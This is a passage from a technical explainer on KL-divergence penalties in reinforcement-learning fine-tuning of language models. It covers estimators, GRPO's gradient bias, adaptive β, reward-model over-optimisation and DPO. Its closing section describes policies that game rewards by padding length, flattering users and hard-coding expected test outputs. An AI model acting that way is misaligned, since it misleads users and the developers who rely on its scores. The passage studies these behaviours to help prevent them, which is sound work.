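When the policy is far from the reference, the term w in k3 can become very large, especially when code applies the formula to a whole response at once. If the policy gives a response a log-probability 10 nats below the reference's, k3 is about 22,000 and k2 is 50. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) ran into this instability with language models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and switched to k2.

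Both models already output a full next-token distribution at each position, so code can calculate the exact divergence there, which is more accurate than relying on the one token drawn. Amini and colleagues introduced an estimator of this kind, which has lower variance than k1. However, storing the full distributions takes a lot of memory because modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba therefore compute the exact terms for only the k most likely tokens and sample one more to represent the rest. With k = 32, a moving reference and forward KL, this method gave the 42.3% average reported above, compared with 34.8% for k3 with the same moving reference.

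### Reward or loss

Code can apply the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. Both OpenAI teams applied it in the reward, where it is treated as a fixed number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual layout for this version, in which each token receives its own penalty and the reward model's score is added at the last token. The loss version adds β times the estimate to the quantity that training minimises, and differentiates the estimate.

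Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, made it common to put the KL penalty in the loss. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, compares each response's score with the group's average, and adds the k3 estimate of the KL divergence for each token to the loss.

An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient. The divergence is an average, Σ π(y) · k(y), and training changes both the probabilities and the values being averaged. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

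Σ k(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇k(y)

The gradient of the expected penalty has two parts. The first accounts for responses becoming more or less frequent, and the second for the penalty estimate changing on each response. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives only the first part. When the penalty is added to the loss instead, automatic differentiation computes only the second, because it cannot differentiate through the random sampling of tokens.

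In the two-response example, let p be the probability of the likelier response, now 0.9. The derivative of the true divergence with respect to p is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, which is positive, so minimising the penalty lowers p towards the reference's 0.5. The table lists the average derivative from each version alongside what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models, an experiment described below. They did not test k2.

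| Estimator and place | Average derivative | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 2.20 | stable |
| k1 in loss | 0 | unstable |
| k2 in loss | 2.20 | – |
| k3 in loss | 4.44 | stable |
| k3 in reward | −2.25 | collapse |

With k1 in the loss, the changes in the two log-ratios cancel on average, so the penalty adds only noise. Unlike k1, k2 has a biased value but the right derivative. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction. It is 2.39 for the response that the policy has made rare and only 0.14 for the one it has made common, so training makes the rare response even rarer.

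When k3 is used in the loss, as in GRPO, its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence. Each sampled token's gradient is weighted in proportion to 1 − w, where w is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. If the policy has made a token 1,000 times as probable as it was under the reference, the weight is 0.999, whereas the correct reverse-KL gradient has a weight of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If the policy has made a token 1,000 times less probable, the weights are 999 and 6.9 in magnitude. GRPO's penalty therefore responds weakly to a newly amplified exploit and very strongly when the policy occasionally samples a token it has made very unlikely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies the second case as a cause of trouble.

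Tang and Munos regard GRPO's version as a bug, because its restraining effect comes entirely from the optional term w − 1, which is meant to reduce noise. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with light regularisation, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two policies start far apart. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

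Several methods correct the gradient while keeping the penalty in the loss. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by π divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor always equals 1, but its derivative restores the missing part of the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the response, which also corrects for the mismatch between the two policies.

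### Shah and colleagues' experiments

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They tried k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per problem, each capped at 1,024 tokens. They tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

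Adding k1 to the loss made Qwen's training unstable at some values of β and Llama's at all but one. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every β. Adding k3 to the reward caused partial or complete collapse throughout. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward did better on every test. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

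Some of that gap may come from the strength of the penalty rather than from bias. In the two-response example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as k1 in the reward at the same β, and in these experiments a larger β lowered the scores of both. Tang and Munos compared the methods at equal divergence and found little difference. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and forward divergence during training, and say that neither directly explains the gap.

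They also checked the theory by putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. In the two-response example, k3 then gives the correct value, 4.44 − 2.25 ≈ 2.20. In a shorter run at β = 0.1, k3 in both places did better than k3 in the loss alone and had the best results on the science questions, while k1 in the reward was best on mathematics.

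In a final set of asynchronous runs, the models kept writing responses during training, so the responses came from policies several updates old. All four versions of the penalty have biased gradients in that setting. Training was unstable without a penalty. Either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, but the other two versions did not. Programs computed all these rewards, so the results concern stability and accuracy more than reward hacking.

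### Whole responses or single tokens

Whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss also determines whether a token's update accounts for divergence at later tokens. In the two-token example from the start, the second choice diverges from the reference only after the likelier first token. Raising that token's probability therefore increases the divergence at the first choice, with a derivative of 2.20, and makes divergence at the second more likely, which adds 0.37 for a total of 2.57. A penalty in the reward captures both parts, because each token's return includes the penalties that follow it. A loss that handles each token separately captures only the 2.20, even with a correct estimator.

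Tang and Munos found that the full gradient reduced the divergence faster when the two models were far apart. Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the per-token loss for reasoning models. They argue that responses are long and rewards reliable, so penalizing an early token for divergence at thousands of later ones does not help. In their search experiments, WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty and a moving reference, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. This result covers one method on one kind of task, and Shah and colleagues found the opposite ranking with shorter responses. For responses of ordinary length and a reward model that might be exploitable, putting k1 in the reward is better supported because it follows the gradient of the objective that the theory describes.

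### Pseudocode and errors to check for

A minimal version with k1 in the reward, and one update per batch, looks like this:

```
reference = frozen copy of the starting policy

repeat:
    y        = response sampled from policy for prompt x
    logp     = policy's log-probability of each token in y
    logp_ref = reference's log-probability of each token in y

    penalty  = stop_gradient(logp - logp_ref)     # k1, one per token
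    reward   = -beta * penalty
    reward[last token] += score(x, y)

    for each position t:
        advantage[t] = sum(reward[t to end]) - baseline(x)

    loss = -sum(stop_gradient(advantage) * logp)
    update policy to reduce loss
```

Most mistakes here raise no error message, and the logged divergence may look normal. These are worth checking:

- The estimator suits its place. In the library VeRL, Shah and colleagues recommend setting `use_kl_in_reward=True` and `kl_penalty="kl"`, which gives k1 in the reward.
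- The arguments are in the right order. PyTorch's `kl_div` function takes the reference's log-probabilities first when the aim is KL(π, π_ref), as in Lambert's sample code.
- The tokens really come from the policy whose probabilities enter the formula. A different sampling temperature, a rule that discards unlikely tokens or an outdated policy breaks this condition. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page, warns that k3 then still gives a non-negative number, but one that estimates neither direction of the divergence.
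- The log-probabilities line up with the tokens. A model's output at one position predicts the next token, so the code must shift one of the two by a place. It must also leave out the prompt and any padding.
- The code sums the per-token penalties if β was chosen for a sum. For a response of 500 tokens, taking the mean instead makes the penalty 500 times weaker.
- The divergence is zero, up to rounding, before the first update. If it is not, the two models differ in their weights, their input formatting or a random setting such as dropout. If it stays at zero once training is under way, the reference is probably sharing the policy's weights.

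## Setting the strength of the penalty

Developers either fix the penalty's strength, β, and accept whatever divergence the run ends at, or set a target divergence and let software adjust β until the policy reaches it. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, but set targets of 6 and 10 nats for their two style tasks.

### Fixing β

A fixed β sets how much the penalty subtracts from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, moving the policy one nat further away improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to give the starting model's outputs a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. A β of 0.1 then subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of those scores per nat.

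With pass-or-fail rewards, a β of similar size can be almost no restraint. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) works out the optimum for a reward of 1 or 0. If the reference passes with probability q, the best penalised policy passes with probability p, where

p / (1 − p) = e^(1/β) · q / (1 − q)

At β = 1, a pass rate of 10% rises to 23% at the optimum. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) treats β = 1 as a stress test and gives 0.04 as a common value when programs check the answers. At 0.04, the factor e^(1/β) is about 72 billion, so a model that passed once in a million tries would pass almost every time at the optimum. If those passes came from fooling a faulty check, the optimal policy would fool it almost every time. In theory, a penalty this weak slows the policy's progress towards such an exploit but does not stop the policy from reaching it.

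### Fixing a target and adapting β

A target for the KL divergence works the same at any reward scale, because multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy earns the most at a divergence of 6 nats. Its strictness depends on the length of the responses, since 6 nats is a far looser limit over 24 tokens than over 500.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β with this rule:

error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

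new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 steps, since 1.02³⁵ is about 2. At 6.3 nats the error would be only 0.05, and β would rise by 0.5%. β stops changing only when the divergence equals the target, so nobody has to know the right β in advance. Clipping keeps a single noisy measurement from changing β by more than 2%.

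The rule also weakens the penalty early in training. The divergence starts at zero, so the error is −0.2 and β falls by 2% at each step until the policy nears the target. After 100 such steps, β would be at 13% of its starting value, and the policy could overshoot the target before β recovered. The starting value therefore still matters. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write in several styles at once. They used an adaptive β but searched over starting values between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats.

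Unlike a fixed β, a KL target can also push the policy further from the reference model. If the policy stays at 4 nats because it has already gained everything useful, a target of 6 lowers β until the policy moves further, and the remaining reward may come mostly from the reward model's errors.

*GuirlVG* (2025), which trained a model to locate items on a computer screen, instead adjusts β for each response, multiplying it by the response's reward divided by the maximum possible reward. The reasoning is that high-scoring responses change the policy most, while an ordinary KL penalty does not necessarily increase with reward. Its results were sensitive to β, and the scaled version did best.

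### Why equal β can give unequal divergence

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. A seed determines a run's random choices, such as which responses the policy samples. β sets how heavily divergence is penalized, but how far a policy diverges also depends on which rewards it finds. A run that samples a high-scoring phrase early will diverge further than one that never samples it. Most runs also end before reaching the optimum, at different distances from it.

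Small differences in the rewards can greatly change the divergence. With normally distributed scores, the optimal policy's divergence is proportional to their variance, so a 20% larger standard deviation gives 44% more divergence at the same β. The increase can be far larger when the policy starts to favor a rare exploit, as in the three-answer example, where halving β raised the divergence from 0.43 to 5.8 nats.

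### Summaries from an over-optimised policy

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to test the effect of too weak a penalty. They trained summarisation policies at different values of β against an early version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, the labellers' preference fell further below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that higher scores went with worse summaries.

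Samples from a policy about 250 nats from the reference are hard to read. For a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Nearly all the printed samples follow one template, in which someone is being stubborn, a string of question marks follows, the situation is "negatively effecting" two things, and the writer begs for help changing it. Many also mention a compromise that someone has already tried. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, which may be why they earned reward from the reward model. At the task's limit of 48 tokens, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, so each token was, on (geometric) average, about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

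Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with their learned reward models.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve in detail with human comparisons is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout. Most runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

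They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n makes that response n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

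KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two responses tie, so *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* presents it as an upper bound. If the reference model always wrote the same response, for example, the divergence would be zero for any n.

With d for the square root of the divergence and R for the gain in gold reward, two formulas fitted the results:

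best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the penalty coefficient.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2b · d = 0, so d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, a − b · ln d − b = 0, so ln d = a/b − 1.

| Method | Divergence at the peak | Gold gain at the peak | Divergence where the gain is zero again |
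|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a²/(4b²) | a²/(4b) | 4 times the peak's |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(2a/b − 2) | b · e^(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the peak's |

For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, the peak comes at 20 nats when b = 0.4 and at 7.4 nats when b = 0.5. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

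These results limit where a developer can reuse a KL target. A target that suited one reward model may be far too loose for a weaker one. A target also should not be reused across optimisation methods, since reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n both to reach the peak gold score and to go past it. The size of the policy mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

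Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, because features such as length no longer correlate with quality in such outputs. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, which therefore keeps rising.

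Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable, because its slope is infinite at zero, so it cannot hold for very small divergences, and because the runs mostly used default PPO settings.

Both curves are averages, and results for single prompts are much noisier. When one prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold scores therefore only approximate what a person would want.

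### Whether the penalty is only early stopping

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while holding the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty affected the gold score like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

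The higher proxy score in the experiment is consistent with the theory, because the penalised optimum is the policy with the highest proxy reward at its divergence. The theory does not imply that the extra proxy reward reflects a real improvement. However, the result is evidence against the stronger claim in Lambert's *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. Lambert cites no experiment for this claim.

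Even if the penalty only imitated early stopping, it would have a practical advantage, because the divergence can level off in a penalised run but keeps growing in an unpenalised one. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, running for twice as many steps as one should would raise the divergence from 20 nats to 80 and cut the gold gain from 1.8 to 1.1.

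Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They also did not know why PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the drift from the reference, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

A later experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests instead that the penalty does more than early stopping does. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions, tuned the strength of the penalty for each model size, and stopped every run early based on its win rate in training. An AI judge then compared the models' responses with reference responses, and the unpenalised runs did worse than the penalised ones.

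| Win rate | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty, early stopping | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, early stopping | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points. One plausible reason for the difference from Gao and colleagues' result is the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch, so PPO's clipping never took effect and only the KL penalty constrained the policy. But they did not compare the runs at equal divergence, so part of the gain may come from an imperfect stopping rule.

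The penalty made a much larger difference when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. With a smaller policy, the judge's scores kept rising after accuracy had peaked, as the outputs filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags. Stopping training at that peak would have avoided much of the damage, so the mathematics runs do not show whether the penalty helps more than early stopping would.

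Gao and colleagues' finding is therefore probably not a general law. The safest reading is that the penalty always limits how far the policy moves and, depending on the algorithm, sometimes also improves the true reward along the way. The reference resets described earlier support this, since they gave a better gold score than any fixed β in one summarisation experiment.

A penalty that is too strong can make the reward level off early. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, this happened even at β = 0.001.

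### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale to find one. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of these. Their theory gives a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

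gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) })

K is the divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the fraction of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the same limit as for any normally distributed reward. The other part comes from the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ · √(2 · ln m) above the mean. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant responses, increasing it further brings no gain that the data can justify.

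A developer should therefore increase the divergence budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 more nats, and increasing them from 600 to 300,000 justifies about 6.2 more.

In the experiments, the peak gold gain closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when a third of the labels were flipped at random. It appeared both with best-of-n and with sampled responses reweighted by exp(r/β) to approximate the penalised optimum. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact shape is uncertain.

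Aouad and colleagues selected from or reweighted 8,192 equally likely responses per prompt rather than training policies, which limits the divergence to about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning uses divergence less efficiently, so their work is more useful for deciding how a divergence budget should grow than for setting its size.

### Direct preference methods

Some methods learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the best penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

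r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z

DPO substitutes this expression into the loss for training a reward model. Z cancels because the loss uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly. The coefficient β still sets the strength of the penalty, but the policy has no explicit proxy to exploit, so one might expect less over-optimisation.

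Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall as β decreased and the divergence grew. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the results to the dataset's own summaries. With weak penalties, this win rate typically peaked after training on a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model drifted much further than the others at the same β and over-optimised almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses in each training pair, had the smallest decline, with little or none in the largest model.

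Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the divergence), fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as the divergence grows, but they don't establish which formula is right.

The decline has a different cause here, which is that comparisons constrain only the responses that appear in them, so the policy can shift probability to others without increasing the loss. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses. Two labellers compare the first two and disagree. Splitting the probability evenly between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does putting all of it on the third response, which nobody has judged. In ordinary penalised training, the penalty would reflect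 such a shift because the software measures the divergence on samples from the policy, which DPO does not take.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reproduced over-optimization using a gold reward model as the judge. The performance of several direct methods peaked after 30–40% of the data. The current policy did not write the training examples, so the paper's remedy reweights them to correct for the mismatch. The reweighting acted much like early stopping. It kept the divergence low, and performance held steady or improved in later passes through the data.

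Rafailov and colleagues also found a drawback of tight KL budgets. Length alone explained a larger share of the change in a response's probability for smaller models and at smaller divergences. They suggest that a policy that can change only a little learns the simplest feature that the data reward. A stronger penalty may therefore leave a bias towards length in place while blocking subtler improvements.

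### What to log

The proxy reward alone cannot reveal over-optimisation, since it rises on both sides of the peak. These measurements help:

- **Proxy reward and penalty, as separate curves.** The penalised total can stay level while both of them climb.
- **Divergence, in total and per token, with the average response length.** Longer responses raise the total even if the drift per token is constant.
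- **β, if it adapts.** If β keeps rising while the divergence stays above its target, the policy is still finding rewards that justify the higher price. An exploit is one possible cause.
- **The score from a second reward model.** Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each part. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the model used for training no longer carried over to the other. The two halves share their labellers' biases, however, so an exploit based on length could raise both scores.
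- **Fresh human comparisons.** During training, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two outputs from the reference and two from the current policy. Small declines are hard to see this way. With 400 two-way comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points.
- **The size of the gradient.** In Ackermann and colleagues' unpenalised runs with an AI judge, it increased as the hacking began. They caution that it could mislead if the reward model has a broad region of wrong but stable high scores.
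- **The text itself.** De Langis and colleagues chose their limit of 20 nats because larger values had gone with repetitive reward hacking. A count of repeated word pairs can flag this automatically, but someone has to read samples to notice less obvious patterns.

The usual training statistics are little help in setting the penalty's strength for direct preference methods. Rafailov and colleagues found no useful relation between a model's win rate and either its loss or how often it ranked the preferred response higher.

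### When to stop

Training should stop when an independent measure of quality peaks. Waiting for the proxy reward to level off means stopping too late. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a toy calculation in which a single parameter θ grows during training. The proxy reward is 1 − e^(−θ), and the true reward is lower by 0.15θ. The true reward peaks at θ ≈ 1.9, where the proxy's slope has fallen to 0.15, but the proxy never stops rising.

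In the simulation, the true reward reached 0.565 at step 10 and dropped to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy rose from 0.85 to 0.97. A rule that tolerated a few noisy evaluations without improvement stopped training at step 9 on average when applied to the true reward, and at step 19 when applied to the proxy. Stopping later lowered the true reward only from 0.560 to 0.547, much less than not stopping at all, though the difference would be larger where the true reward declines more steeply.

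A noisy measure often dips before the real peak, so it is better to save checkpoints, train a little past the apparent maximum and then go back to the best one. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high, and a final comparison on new prompts corrects for this.

A developer can also use these measurements to set β or the target for later runs. They can run one pilot with a weak penalty, plot the independent measure against the divergence, and set the target somewhat below the divergence at which the measure peaks. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller policy may be enough for the pilot when the training method is PPO, although they compared only two sizes. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with direct methods, small models over-optimised much sooner, so a pilot for those methods should use the full-sized model. The developer should run a new pilot if the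 reward model or algorithm changes, or if response length changes a lot.

If quality peaks too low to be useful, changing the penalty's strength will not help much, and the developer needs better rewards. One option is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons and continue training. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b · d · ln k to the gold gain. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add together, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

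## Reward hacking that the penalty does not stop

The KL penalty works best against exploits that are rare under the reference policy and earn moderate rewards. It is much weaker against exploits that are common or earn extremely high rewards, and adjusting β does not fully fix this. Researchers have also found problems with what the penalty measures and with the policy it makes optimal. In 2026, several groups compared it with alternatives.

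### Extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. Rewards are heavy-tailed if P(reward > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(at) · P(reward > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. If the rewards of the reference's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

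The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. This adds at least about c to the expected reward, because c/t of the responses now score more than t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(reward > t)), which goes to zero as t grows if the reward has a heavy tail.

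For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A reward above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference. Moving a probability of 0.001 onto such responses adds at least about 1,000 to the expected reward. The divergence is about

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) − 0.001 = 0.0197 nats

so even at β = 100 the penalty would be only 2 points. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same move would cost about 1,000 nats.

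For language models, the theorem requires that the text so far depends only on the tokens chosen and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both conditions hold in ordinary training with a reward model. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot have a much higher true reward than the reference. The proxy reward can therefore be enormous with almost no improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

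The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing. The true reward might then grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits account for most of the reward, lowering quality reduces the reward only slightly and leaves more of the allowed divergence for more extreme exploits.

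They also measured the tails of the scores from two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama passages looked roughly normal, which would mean light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

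Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it for 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama by 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 points.

These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails are also not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues proved that the true reward grows without limit as β falls, but their proof assumes that the true reward is unbounded and light-tailed, and that the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Real errors are probably not independent, since Gao and colleagues saw the true reward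 fall.

An example shows why independence matters. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy measures quality exactly, except for middling responses (quality between −1 and 1), where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but nearly all scores above 6 come from middling responses with large positive errors. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore cannot raise average quality much above 1.

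### Clipping the reward

Capping each response's reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because moving a probability of 0.001 onto any set of responses can then raise the average reward by at most a thousandth of the reward's range. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward instead makes the problem worse, since the policy can reach the cap with a few extreme responses and then reduce its divergence to almost nothing.

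Clipping can also stop ordinary exploits that score far above good answers. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the exploit scores 5 and takes 88% of the probability. If the developer caps rewards at 1, the exploit scores the same as the good answer, and its share falls to 0.3% while the good answer's rises to 76%. But the developer has to know where to put the cap. A cap below the good answer's score would reduce that answer's advantage over the dull one, and no cap helps against an exploit whose score is in the normal range. Policies still exploit pass-or-fail rewards, which have a built-in cap.

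The true reward can also be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, since stock returns are heavy-tailed. If its profits and losses were clipped, it could get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

### Exploits that cost little

A policy can adopt a habit without diverging much from the reference if the reference already has it. If a fraction q of the reference's responses have some property, a policy whose responses all have it must diverge from the reference by at least ln(1/q). That is 0.69 nats if half of the reference's responses have the property and 4.6 nats if one in a hundred do.

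Length is especially easy to exploit, because padding a reply barely raises the penalty as long as the added sentences are ones the reference might have written. Suppose the reference has a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence, so its replies average five sentences. A policy that lowers this chance to 10% writes ten sentences on average. Each decision to stop or continue adds 0.037 nats to the KL divergence, so doubling the average length adds only 0.37 nats in total.

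The same applies to flattery. Suppose the reference praises the user's question in 30% of its replies, and the reward model adds 0.3 points for praise. At β = 0.1, all else being equal, the optimal policy gives praise 90% of the time, yet diverges from the reference by less than 0.8 nats. Someone monitoring the run for unusual divergence would probably not notice the change. Keeping praise to 40% would take a β of about 0.68. That β would limit a real improvement worth 0.3 points just as much.

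For pass-or-fail rewards, the effect of the penalty depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a coding model can pass a test either by solving the problem or by a simple bypass, such as hard-coding the expected output. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model does, whatever the value of β. If the reference model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and bypasses it 0.1% of the time, solutions outnumber bypasses by 300 to 1. If it solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and still bypasses it 0.1% of the time, bypasses outnumber solutions by 1,000 to 1.

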